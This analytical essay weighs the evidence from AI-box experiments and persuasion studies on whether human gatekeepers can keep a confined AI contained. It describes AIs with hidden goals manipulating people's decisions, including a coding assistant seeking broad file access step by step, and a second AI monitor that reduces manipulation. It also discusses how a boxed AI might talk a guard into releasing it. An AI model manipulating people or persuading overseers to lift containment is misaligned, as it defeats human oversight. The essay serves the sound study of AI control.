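Researchers also exclude careless participants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports excluding 17 of the 140 students recruited for its first experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Dropping inattentive gatekeepers could distort an AI-box experiment, because a gatekeeper who ignores the AI will probably keep it in. Checking attention before the conversation starts would avoid discarding people for the way they refused.

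Randomised studies can recruit many paid participants, but those participants have little reason to hold out. Russell and McFadzean had told a mailing list that they did not expect to change their minds. A typical online worker has never argued for boxing, may not have heard of it, and earns the same wage whatever the outcome. The conversations are also short, often about 15 minutes.

An experimenter could restore some of what is missing, but it would be expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, paying 500 gatekeepers to play for two hours each would cost £12,000, and a bonus of £100 for every refusal could add as much as £50,000. Experts would be harder to recruit, because there may not be 500 people in the world with experience of guarding a dangerous AI.

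### 120 people and an AI with a hidden goal

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make four decisions while talking with an AI. Participants chose between two job candidates, decided how much of a computer to open to a coding assistant, picked a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. It achieved its goal 65.4% of the time. When a second AI watched the conversation and privately warned participants about manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4%.

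The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and paid them the wage it recommends. The participants' average age was just under 30. All had to be fluent in English, have taken part in at least five earlier studies and have a 100% approval rate, meaning that researchers had accepted all their previous work. These filters keep out people who click through a study without reading, but they may also favour people who are good at doing what they are asked, a trait that may not suit a gatekeeper.

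The participants knew much less than a gatekeeper does. To keep them from suspecting the AI, the researchers used an honest one in half the conversations. They explained the design only at the end. A bad choice hurt an imaginary employer or a simulated portfolio. Nobody asked participants to resist anything, so the study measures how often an AI can steer people who are not on guard.

Participants chose the option the AI favoured in 65.4% of decisions, but the AI changed a smaller share, because some people would have preferred the weaker candidate or the worse fund anyway. The study cannot show how many, because no group made the same decisions without the AI.

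The decision about the coding assistant is the closest of the four to guarding a box. The assistant was supposed to help build a simple website, but its hidden goal was to read and write files throughout the participant's home directory. It asked for permissions step by step, and participants could refuse each time, as a gatekeeper can. However, someone setting up a website expects to grant some access and has no reason to treat every request as an attempt to escape.

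Wachowiak and colleagues also tested whether the AI did better when it had a participant's personality scores and answers to questions about chatbots, programming and investing. They found no reliable improvement, but thought the study might have been too small to detect one. Tuxedage avoided playing friends partly because a friend would know more about the gatekeeper. The finding does little to address that concern, because a questionnaire provides much less knowledge of a person than years of friendship.

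The researchers did write a scenario in which a boxed AI tries to convince its safety operator to give it unrestricted internet access. It was one of 14 scenarios in a separate set of simulations, in which language models took the place of the human participants. Because no person played the safety operator, the study contains no human release rate for a boxed AI, and it would be a mistake to quote the 65.4% as one.

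### Persuaders who were paid to succeed

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and assigned 888 to be quiz takers and 354 to be persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Persuaders were told which answer to promote, sometimes the right one and sometimes the wrong one, and earned money when a quiz taker chose it. Some quiz takers talked with a human persuader, some with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone.

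The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They had slightly more reason to be suspicious than the participants who hired candidates and chose funds, and following bad advice cost them money. Even so, they chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was promoting it and 59.9% of the time when a human was.

Quiz takers who worked alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. The error rate was 38% when a paid human promoted the wrong answer and 45% when Claude did. Compared with working alone, the paid humans therefore misled people on about eight more questions in every 100, and Claude on about 15 more. Reporting only the 45% would make Claude's effect look three times as large as it was.

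An AI-box experiment needs a similar comparison, because some gatekeepers may release the AI out of boredom or curiosity, whatever it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues had a control group chat with an AI about a neutral subject. If 10% of gatekeepers in such a group opened the box after discussing gardening for two hours, an experimenter would have to subtract those 10 percentage points from the other groups' release rates to estimate the effect of the AI's arguments.

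Liu and colleagues ran a second study with another AI, DeepSeek v3, but had no time to recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, using only the question types that both studies included. DeepSeek got quiz takers to accept wrong answers 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the humans. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because quiz takers were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

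Hackenburg and colleagues gave the human persuaders stronger incentives. The best persuaders in their skilled groups could win up to £1,000, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm earned £140 an hour. The AI systems beat the canvassers by 5.9 percentage points at changing people's views on policy, and ordinary online workers by 8.2 points. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They could leave after two exchanges, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

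In short conversations about policy, persuaders in the same group differed surprisingly little in how persuasive they were, typically by less than a percentage point, and none did reliably better than the AI. People who discuss AI-box games often credit a release to the AI player's exceptional talent, which may be right when the player prepares for one gatekeeper and talks for hours.

In the last of the four experiments, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with the control group, the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence. This is better evidence about gatekeepers than a change in stated opinion, because participants gave up money. But most people have nothing against Save the Children, whereas a gatekeeper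 has usually resolved not to let the AI out.

Another way to make a conversation matter to participants is to let them choose the subject. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked 106 people to name a real decision they faced, such as whether to leave a stressful job. OpenAI's GPT-5 then argued against whichever side they leaned towards. This shifted their views significantly more than a control conversation did. However, participants only reported their beliefs and did not have to act on them.

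Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. This fading would matter to a political campaign, but it would not help a guard who, like SoundLogic, had already let the AI out.

### Whether people learn to distrust the AI

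Participants in these studies began with little reason to think that the AI was working against them, but some worked it out. In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, mainly because of questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became warier, and from then on followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Staying that sure while a human persuader argued for the wrong answer had no clear effect.

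That seems to favour the guards, who would have far more than ten conversations to learn from. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a much less reassuring result for people who don't find out whether the AI was right. Participants discussed five questions on science, logic and probability with an AI adviser. When they weren't told the correct answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that had always been right 38%, and the researchers concluded that a good record had made no difference. When they were told the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

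The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. People working alone got 70% of Liu and colleagues' questions right, so they often knew enough to notice bad advice. In the other study, students who tried the questions beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, because few people can check dozens of claims about British policy during a conversation. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

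A gatekeeper's situation is closer to that of the people with the hard questions. Nobody tells gatekeepers whether the AI's assurances were true, and an AI that knows more than they do can choose subjects on which they can't detect its false claims. An experiment that revealed the truth after every conversation would therefore overstate how well people do the job, unless the gatekeepers' employer could provide the same feedback.

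Participants in the last of the advice experiments also followed an AI more often than another person, 83% of the time compared with 65%. If gatekeepers react the same way, a game in which they know a human is playing the AI could make release look less likely than it would be with a real system. But the participants saw the AI as an adviser, and gatekeepers who see it as a prisoner might trust it less than they would trust a person.

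### Students and online workers

Even a large randomised study describes only the kind of people who took part. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* used two groups, 158 online workers with an average age of 39 and 126 psychology students with an average age of 21 who earned course credit. Jones and Bergen (2026) give every system's results for each group in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each figure below is the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the AI for the human. The "persona" was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang.

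| AI system | Online workers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% of 147 games | 69.2% of 107 games |
| LLaMa with persona | 64.7% of 139 | 45.4% of 108 |
| LLaMa without persona | 47.1% of 70 | 26.4% of 53 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% of 76 | 27.7% of 65 |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 27.4% of 73 | 18.3% of 60 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% of 71 | 16.7% of 54 |

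Every system fooled the online workers more often than the students, by 6 to 21 percentage points. The systems rank almost the same in both groups, except that LLaMa and GPT-4.5 without the persona swap places, and their rates among the students differ by about a percentage point. If the same is true of AI-box experiments, testing with online workers could show which of two AIs is the more dangerous persuader, but not how often a company's own guards would release either one.

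Adjusting the figures for the participants' backgrounds would probably not help. Jones and Bergen asked about age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots, among other things, and found nothing that predicted accuracy in both groups. The students did better with nearly every line of questioning. Unlike the online workers, they could also tell to some extent how well they had done. An experimenter who had tested only the online workers would have had no obvious way to predict the students' results.

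Five minutes is very short compared with an AI-box game, but Jones and Bergen also ran a third test, with 205 online workers, in which every conversation lasted 15 minutes. LLaMa with the persona passed as human in 55.6% of games, down from 64.7% in the shorter test, though a drop of that size could be chance. ELIZA's rate fell from 27.4% to 16.8%. More time seems, if anything, to help a person detect a machine. It might make a gatekeeper's task harder, since the AI player can use the extra time to persuade, as Yudkowsky did with McFadzean.

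Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for accuracy and letting them practise with feedback. Each change would bring a randomised study closer to the conditions a real guard would face. An experimenter would have to test these changes within a single study, because comparisons between studies can be badly misleading. Rathi, Bergen and Jones give an example in *Judging the Judges*. An earlier experiment suggested that people who only read the transcript of a Turing test are 16.2 percentage points less accurate than those who ask the questions, but the readers and questioners came from different populations. When the researchers drew both groups from the same pool of students, the questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

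Comparing Yudkowsky's gatekeepers with a few hundred online workers would have the same flaw. The two groups would differ in age, education, interest in AI and much else besides commitment, so if the online workers released the AI less often, that would not show that commitment makes people easier to persuade. To isolate commitment, an experimenter would have to vary it within one population, for example by asking a random half of the gatekeepers to defend boxing in writing before they play.

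### Language models as gatekeepers

Some researchers replace the human participants with language models. This is cheap, and no one has to endure hours of manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues spent $1,050 on model access for 16,212 simulated conversations and their preliminary tests. An experimenter can also reset a language model and test it again from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a person.

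A simulated gatekeeper is useful only if it gives way when a person would. Wachowiak and colleagues checked this by rerunning their four human scenarios with language models making the decisions. No single model predicted the human results well, because each tended to make the same choice every time. Averaging several models came closer to the human results, but many differences remained, and the models were generally harder to manipulate than people. The researchers recommend their simulations for finding weaknesses and comparing designs, but advise against using them to estimate how susceptible people are.

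The results of such a simulation also depend on design choices unrelated to human behaviour. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave the simulated decision-makers different personality descriptions, the hostile AI's success rate ranged from 24.5% to 50%, so an experimenter could double a simulated release rate by rewriting the gatekeeper's description. The success rate varied even more across scenarios and combinations of models, from under 10% to over 90%.

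Moore and colleagues found a stranger weakness in simulated participants. Ordinary language models playing a person shifted their views more when a program kept repeating one sentence stating that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued its case. In one example, about whether governments should be allowed to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments moved the simulated person by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeating that the claim was false moved it by 0.89. The researchers did not try the repetition on real people, but few would be likely to react that way.

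This could easily mislead someone choosing an AI player. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading AI systems and the repeating program by how far each moved a simulated person. The repeating program came second when an ordinary language model played the person, and first when the model also had a description of how a person's beliefs fit together.

The researchers' own simulator ranked it last. This simulator represents a person as a network of connected beliefs, so that accepting one claim makes related claims more or less likely. It splits each message into separate claims and updates the network by fixed rules before a language model writes the reply. Another language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving the simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary language model 65. But the new simulator was barely better than the others at matching the beliefs people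 ended up with, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145. So although it looks more human than an ordinary language model, it isn't clearly better at predicting what a particular person will do.

Simulating a gatekeeper may be harder still. Moore and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after every message. Opinions hardly moved in one group of 44 people, while in another group of 40 they shifted a long way early on and then moved partway back. The final opinion is what counts in a study of opinions, but a gatekeeper can release the AI at any point in the conversation, including at the peak of a shift that would later have partly reversed. A simulator that gets the average final opinion right could still get the number of releases wrong.

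Language models are also worse than humans at judging other people's conversations. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts that their student readers had judged, and it was significantly worse than the students at telling people from machines. Newer models may do better. But until a simulated gatekeeper has predicted the results of a real AI-box experiment, its release rate can't be assumed to match that of human gatekeepers.

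### Participants who let an AI answer

An experimenter who recruits only people may still end up testing language models. An online worker can paste the AI player's message into a chatbot and send back whatever it writes. The experimenter would then record the decision as a person's, although all the resistance came from the chatbot. Using a chatbot this way would also break the 2002 rule against consulting friends, at least in spirit.

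Researchers take various precautions against participants using outside help. Liu and colleagues, following 2025 recommendations by Veselovsky and others, told participants they would be excluded for using web searches or generative AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone, and prevented human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. In the first experiment on AI advisers, the researchers excluded a student who admitted to consulting outside sources. None of these measures stops a participant who retypes answers from a chatbot on their phone and doesn't mention it.

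Participants would be more tempted to get help in an AI-box experiment than in a ten-question quiz, because two hours of argument is tiring and the rules require the gatekeeper to keep replying. An experimenter might also offer a bonus for refusing to release the AI, to make participants care, and this would give them another reason to get help.

Suppose people release the AI in 30% of games and chatbots do so in 5%. If a fifth of the gatekeepers secretly let a chatbot answer for them and accept its decision, the experimenter will measure a release rate of 25%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this from distorting comparisons between groups. If a warning reduced people's release rate from 30% to 20% but had no effect on chatbots, the measured rate would fall only from 25% to 17%, making the warning look less effective than it is. Chatbot use could also raise the measured release rate, because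 a language model that yields to simple repetition might release the AI more often than a person would.

The surest precaution is to have gatekeepers play in a supervised room without their phones. That would limit recruitment to people who live nearby and have an afternoon free, and at a university most recruits would be students.

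## Who volunteers, what they believe and which games are reported

Most gatekeepers in the published AI-box games have a particular interest in whether people can confine an AI, which students in university experiments usually don't. They largely came from one community, which formed around the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced the experiment and later around LessWrong, a discussion forum he founded. Several selection effects make these gatekeepers different from the general public, and each could change how often gatekeepers release the AI.

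### From hearing about the game to playing it

Plenty of people outside that community have heard of the experiment. The webcomic *xkcd* joked about it in 2014, and LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page lists a discussion of the comic with 234 comments. But the people who play often seem to have found it through Yudkowsky's own writing. The AI player who wrote *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, about a game in 2022, had read about the experiment in a book of Yudkowsky's essays. Both of Tuxedage's opponents in September 2013 belonged to LessWrong's chat channel. Players like these have probably read the arguments against boxing before they play.

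Most readers never volunteer, and those who do tend to be curious or confident. SoundLogic, for example, wanted to find out what could possibly move him. A commenter on Tuxedage's post thought incurious people were unlikely to play, "much less pay to play it". Another commenter, who didn't offer to play, could easily imagine losing, because their political views had changed so much in a year and a half that their past and present selves would consider each other dangerously deluded. If such people stay away, the games leave out some of those who might be easiest to persuade, as well as those who would find the games too boring to engage with.

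The AI player then decides whom to accept. One would-be gatekeeper had offered several times without finding an opponent, and described "a shortage of prospective AIs and a glut of prospective Gatekeepers". This let AI players be choosy. Yudkowsky chose people for their beliefs about boxing. Tuxedage refused to play anyone they knew personally, which they said ruled out many people on the site. Tuxedage thought friends were easier to beat, so this rule may have lowered their release rate.

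The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar shortage. Participants assigned to a human persuader were less likely to get a conversation, because a persuader had to be free. The software recorded every assignment, so the researchers could check whether the missing conversations affected the AI's lead, and they found no effect. The same check can't be done for AI-box games, because nobody has a list of the gatekeepers who never found an AI player.

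Gatekeepers also set conditions. Alexei wanted an opponent who had already played the AI at least once, to avoid wasting time on an easy win. Another volunteer insisted on publishing the log and reported that every AI player had backed out. Games against beginner AI players and games with public logs may therefore be rarer than if players were paired at random.

The fees narrowed the group further, favouring people who were well off or very eager. Tuxedage first asked for $150 to play and another $150 for a win, hoping to discourage requests, but people offered so much that Tuxedage raised the price to $300 to play and $450 for a win. One commenter would have loved to be a gatekeeper but didn't have $300 to spare, and suggested playing for $5. Gatekeepers paid the $300 before the conversation began and could not recover it by refusing to let the AI out, so they were mainly buying the experience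 of facing a good AI player.

Some of these filters probably raise the release rate and others lower it, so a researcher can't correct the published results by simply assuming that volunteers are easier to persuade than other people.

### Do unusual beliefs make people easier to persuade?

Some readers of Tuxedage's post attributed the releases to the community's habits of thought. One wondered whether its members were "too capable of taking arguments seriously", a problem that the general population, and even AI researchers, were less prone to.

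Another reader gave a more detailed explanation. People who reason in terms of expected utility judge an action by multiplying the value of each possible consequence by its probability and adding up the results. An action has far more possible consequences than anyone can consider in a conversation, and the AI mentions only a few, choosing the benefits of release and the harms of confinement. A gatekeeper who treats that partial sum as the full one will eventually let the AI out.

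The size of the imagined consequences can also affect whether a gatekeeper is persuaded. Suppose an AI offers a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion lives. Someone who multiplies the two numbers gets 8,000 lives and may feel obliged to take the offer seriously, unlike someone who ignores such small chances or doubts that anybody could know the probability. On this view, a gatekeeper who has never learned to multiply probabilities by consequences has one less weakness.

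A third reader replied that the AI player would instead tell "reasonable people" outside the community that imprisoning a being that had done nothing wrong was unchristian or illiberal. An outsider might find huge hypothetical numbers silly but still care a great deal about justice, loyalty or religious duty. This seems a good answer, because the AI player can choose different arguments for different gatekeepers, including outsiders. Tuxedage said that a high proportion of the arguments in the game with SoundLogic were tailored to SoundLogic.

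Before his game, SoundLogic told Tuxedage that a confined superhuman AI would have a 30% chance of winning against SoundLogic himself and a 70% chance against the average person. After releasing the AI, he raised both figures to between 99% and 100%. His first answers may show only that he thought himself harder to fool than most people, but they also suggest that not every member of the community considered it unusually vulnerable.

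Membership may also help a gatekeeper resist. People who have spent years reading about AI risk know why a confined AI might lie to them, and even a short warning made participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments harder to persuade. The community's beliefs could therefore raise the release rate in one way and lower it in another. To measure the overall effect, an experimenter would need the same AI system to talk with members and outsiders under the same rules and stakes. The outsiders should come from more than one background, since an engineer and a priest may have different weak points.

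### Justin Corwin's games

The most promising lead on outsiders is a series of games that Justin Corwin, another early AI player, reported in 2002. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers approached him, whereas Corwin approached the people in his 26 games himself. Corwin also set no time limit. A participant in a later online discussion said that Corwin won 24 of the 26. In a 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues cited Corwin's July 2002 mailing-list post as a replication of Yudkowsky's result.

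A reader of Tuxedage's 2013 post gave a fuller description of a series of "purported experiments", working from what they called "extremely fallible" memory. The reader recalled that the gatekeepers had probably all come from outside the LessWrong community. A fundamentalist Christian woman refused to release the AI, or even to discuss it past a certain point, because she considered the field of artificial intelligence immoral. Everyone else let the AI out. The AI player had tried several kinds of AI, including completely honest ones, and the unfriendly ones got out sooner on average.

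Someone replied with a link to the July 2002 post, suggesting that this was what the reader remembered. The next reply just says "Retracted!", which may refer to either the recollection or Tuxedage's claim, earlier in the discussion, that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI.

The accounts don't quite match. If one woman was the only person to refuse, the AI would have won 25 of the 26 games, not 24. The reader also remembered a blogger, while Corwin wrote to a mailing list, so the two accounts could be about different games. The date is slightly puzzling too, because Yudkowsky announced his own second game that same month. Corwin either played very quickly or had started earlier.

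If the figure of 24 is right, the release rate was 92%, compared with 60% for Yudkowsky and 50% for Tuxedage. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99%. Even a rate of 75% would be hard to reconcile with the idea that only people who know the community's arguments well let the AI out. The woman's refusal, which rested on a belief that ended the discussion, would suggest that outsiders can also have unusual strengths.

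But the interval covers only chance, and the larger uncertainties are about how the games worked. Approaching people avoids relying on those who ask to play, but we still don't know whom Corwin chose or how many declined. With no time limit, a gatekeeper could not win by waiting for time to run out, so the games may have favoured the AI. The later accounts also don't establish what the gatekeepers stood to lose. Corwin's games are a reason to run a properly recorded study with outsiders, and it would be a mistake to add the 24 releases to any total before that study is done.

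### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A case from Google shows how an evaluator's beliefs can shape what they conclude about an AI. In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI organization, began testing whether LaMDA, a conversational AI system, used discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. In 2022 he and a collaborator presented their evidence to the company.

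Lemoine was also an ordained priest. He told *The Washington Post* that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. He wrote publicly that he based his opinions about its personhood and sentience on his religious beliefs.

Google said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy and dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded".

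Lemoine acted on his beliefs about LaMDA by publishing an edited conversation with it and seeking a lawyer to represent it. He was not a gatekeeper, since Google had not asked him to resist persuasion, he had no box to open, and nobody has shown that LaMDA was trying to persuade him. But someone who believes that an AI is a person may think it is wrong to confine it. That motive differs greatly from the expected-utility reasoning that some readers blamed for the releases in the games. Lemoine's case therefore gives some support to the view that people with different beliefs have different weak points.

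Lemoine's case does not show how common conclusions like his are. He became famous because he disagreed with his employer, while newspapers had little reason to report on evaluators who tested LaMDA and noticed nothing remarkable. A single case also cannot separate the effect of his religious beliefs from that of many hours of conversation, although he said the beliefs mattered a great deal.

### Whether to publish the conversations

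Lemoine published his conversation, so outsiders could read and judge it. Yudkowsky kept his AI-box conversations secret because he expected readers to say that they would not have been convinced. He wanted to make it harder for supporters of boxing to end up "logicking themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them".

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) describes a release in a later game in detail. The highest-rated comment on it recalled Yudkowsky's objection and then showed that he had a point. The commenter wrote that, if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here", though they then qualified this. They may well have been right about themselves. But as a reader of Tuxedage's post explained, people who can defeat one tactic tend to think they can defeat the person using it, who would have tried something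 else on them.

Secrecy can also protect the players, since a conversation may expose a gatekeeper's private weaknesses or contain things the AI player would be ashamed to say in public. Tuxedage confirmed that such concerns were among their reasons for keeping logs private, and turned down an offer of $20 for the log of the game with SoundLogic.

A critic in the same discussion thought Yudkowsky's argument missed the point. People who are sure that an argument would not work on them can easily accept that it would work on somebody else, just as they can see that power corrupts people without imagining themselves as dictators. A company also has to worry about every guard it might employ. On this view, a varied collection of successful transcripts would strengthen the case against boxing. It could also help future guards prepare, though another reader doubted that a few logs would make anyone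 immune.

This criticism seems right about any claim that goes beyond one person's confidence in themselves. Secrecy works best against someone who insists that nothing could persuade them. Everyone else needs to know whether the gatekeeper tried to refuse, whether the AI player followed the rules, and whether the two agreed on the result beforehand. Secrecy hides almost all the evidence on the first two.

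*About the AI-Box experiment* (2011) shows how quickly the argument turns to trust. A LessWrong user suspected that an AI player could win by threatening the gatekeeper in real life. Another user replied that the rules forbid this and that Yudkowsky had denied breaking them. The sceptic said they could not be rationally convinced of anything that happened in the chat until they saw it. A third user answered that seeing the log would not be enough because it might be fake, and that a determined sceptic would have to watch the game in person.

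The objection that a log could be forged is stronger now than it was in 2011, because a language model can write hours of plausible conversation in minutes. Readers could still use a genuine log to check how hard the gatekeeper argued and whether the AI player offered anything the rules prohibit, but it would not show a private agreement made before the game. Choosing the gatekeeper independently would address concerns about collusion better than demanding the log.

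As a compromise, MixedNuts, the gatekeeper who had beaten Tuxedage in January 2013, read the log of the game with SoundLogic and confirmed the result and that the players had followed the rules. This is better evidence than the players' word alone, because MixedNuts knew from experience what a serious game looked like and had no obvious reason to flatter an opponent he had beaten. However, Tuxedage chose him and called him only a "sorta independent authority", and he could not tell from the log whether the players had arranged anything elsewhere.

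Tuxedage also gave the winnings to MIRI so that nobody could suspect a secret refund to SoundLogic. The donation makes such a refund less likely, but it doesn't show how much SoundLogic minded losing $40.

One reader hoped that a panel of suitable judges would review all the logs and report on them. The panel could protect the players' privacy and still report whether each gatekeeper had engaged, followed the rules and seemed to want to win. Somebody other than the players would have to appoint the judges to avoid the problem with MixedNuts. The judges would also need to see the refusals, because if they read only successful games, they could not tell how those differ from failures.

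Whether a game's log is published has so far depended partly on who won. In 2013 Tuxedage recalled four or five public logs and said they weren't "particularly interesting" because in each one the gatekeeper refused to release the AI. A participant in another discussion explained that AI players who win don't want to give away a strategy they might use again. Anyone who had read only the public logs at that time would have concluded that the AI always loses.

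### Games nobody reports

Players can keep a conversation secret and still announce its result. But many players may never announce anything, which is a more serious problem than secrecy for estimating a release rate.

The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* puts the AI's success at "about half the time". This fits the best-known records, in which Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won six of 11 games. But in 2013 Tuxedage wrote that there had been a great many experiments and that a win for the AI was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". His estimate differs from the essay's because it includes games that hardly anybody has heard of, as well as the famous ones. Adding Corwin's reported results to the 11 games would raise the AI's success rate to 81%, or 30 releases out of 37.

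There are clear signs that both refusals and releases are missing from the record. SoundLogic had won every earlier game as gatekeeper, but Tuxedage did not say how many there were, so an unknown number of refusals is absent from any count. MixedNuts announced his second refusal in a brief comment on someone else's post. Tuxedage searched hard for an AI win by anyone other than Yudkowsky but found none until a reader linked to an obscure post. The reader thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one more win had gone unrecorded.

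Missing games would do little harm if players reported releases and refusals equally often. Suppose the true release rate is p, and players report a share a of all releases and a share b of all refusals. The release rate among reported games is then

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

When a and b are equal, they cancel and the reported rate is correct. When they differ, the error can be enormous.

| True release rate | Releases reported | Refusals reported | Release rate among reported games |
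|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 50% | Half | Half | 50% |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | All | 47% |

AI players could therefore win about half of the reported games even if they win nearly all games or almost none. Unless people also changed which games they reported, collecting more reports would only give a more precise estimate of the win rate among reported games, not among all games played.

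Nobody knows whether reporting favors releases or refusals. A release makes a more surprising story, and an AI player who wins gains a reputation for persuasion. But gatekeepers may be too embarrassed to report a release, or proud enough of a refusal to announce it. Votes on LessWrong don't settle the question. Tuxedage's post about losing in January 2013 has 80 points, the one about winning twice has 79, and the one about losing twice has 62, so readers welcomed reports of failure from a well-known player. But in 2022, a less familiar AI player received seven points for reporting a refusal, compared with 56 for pinkgothic's account of a release.

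Players could avoid the problem by announcing each game before it starts. datawitch, the gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, understood that players were supposed to do this on LessWrong but didn't bother, and told only a few friends. The AI player who lost in 2022 came closer to doing this. They asked for an opponent on the forum, updated the post when they were scheduling the game, and reported the loss in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*. If all players did the same, readers could at least see which results were missing and calculate the highest and lowest release rates consistent with the gaps. If 100 games were announced and the only results were the 11 from Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 95%. With 95 results, the range would be five percentage points wide.

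## What a release and a refusal each show

If players announced every game and reported every result, readers could calculate a release rate, but the meaning of any one result would still depend on the gatekeeper and on the claim readers want to test. That claim might be that an AI can persuade some guard, that gatekeepers of a certain kind give way at a certain rate, or that a particular arrangement is safe.

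| Gatekeeper | What a release shows | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Confident advocate of boxing, playing for $10 | This person was wrong to be certain, though perhaps not trying very hard | This person could resist this AI player |
| Someone with thousands of dollars to lose | Real money did not prevent a release | The money may have decided the matter, however good the arguments were |
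| Player who decides in character | Release seemed right within the story | The character had reasons to refuse, which a real guard may not share |
| Guard whom a company has screened and trained | The company's arrangement can fail | The arrangement held once |
| One of several hundred paid participants | Little alone, but it counts towards a rate | Little alone, but it counts towards a rate |

A release by someone with a strong reason to refuse is the best evidence that an AI can persuade some guard. A release by a role-player is weaker evidence, because the player may have let the AI out only to make a better story. Neither a release nor a refusal by a volunteer shows whether a company's arrangement is safe, since the company might never have hired that volunteer.

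People also disagree about how much a release weakens the case for boxing. In one online discussion, a commenter compared boxes to locks, seatbelts and treaties, which sometimes fail but are still worth having. Another replied that Yudkowsky's experiment addressed the stronger claim that a box would be enough on its own. Both were right, and a release refutes the stronger claim but leaves open whether boxing is a useful extra precaution.

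Someone argued that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can bring the risk below 1%, because the AI could persuade the guard to switch the other precautions off. The reply was that some precautions make the AI less likely to try, and if it tried in only one conversation out of ten, the risk per conversation would be 0.1%. The 1% minimum therefore applies only to precautions that the guard can disable.

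### How much one game should change a reader's mind

A calculation with invented figures shows why the gatekeeper's motive matters so much. Suppose an AI player is either a strong or a weak persuader, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the player is strong. An indifferent gatekeeper releases the AI with probability 0.6 if the player is strong and 0.4 if the player is weak. For a motivated gatekeeper, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.05.

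Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating the reader's opinion:

odds of strong to weak after the game = odds before × (probability of the result if strong / probability of the result if weak).

The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 and multiplies them by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 if an indifferent gatekeeper releases the AI, or by 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 if a motivated gatekeeper does.

| Gatekeeper and result | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | Hypothesis favoured | Chance that the player is strong, starting from 20% |
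|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, release | 0.6 | 0.4 | Strong, by 1.5 to 1 | 27% |
| Indifferent, refusal | 0.4 | 0.6 | Weak, by 1.5 to 1 | 14% |
| Motivated, release | 0.5 | 0.05 | Strong, by 10 to 1 | 71% |
| Motivated, refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 | Weak, by 1.9 to 1 | 12% |

A release by a motivated gatekeeper is powerful evidence of a strong persuader, because a weak one would hardly ever get a release. A refusal by the same gatekeeper is much less informative, since even a strong persuader fails half the time. One release favours the strong hypothesis by about 10 to 1, while three refusals favour the weak hypothesis by only 6.9 to 1 and four by 13 to 1, so it would take four refusals to outweigh one release.

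Readers often don't know whether a gatekeeper was motivated. If they think motivated and unmotivated gatekeepers are equally likely, the probability of a release is 0.55 with a strong player and 0.225 with a weak one, so a release favours the hypothesis that the player is strong by only 2.4 to 1. A convincing interview before the game, of the kind Hal Finney proposed, could raise that ratio to 10 to 1 or lower it to 1.5 to 1, depending on whether it showed that the gatekeeper was motivated.

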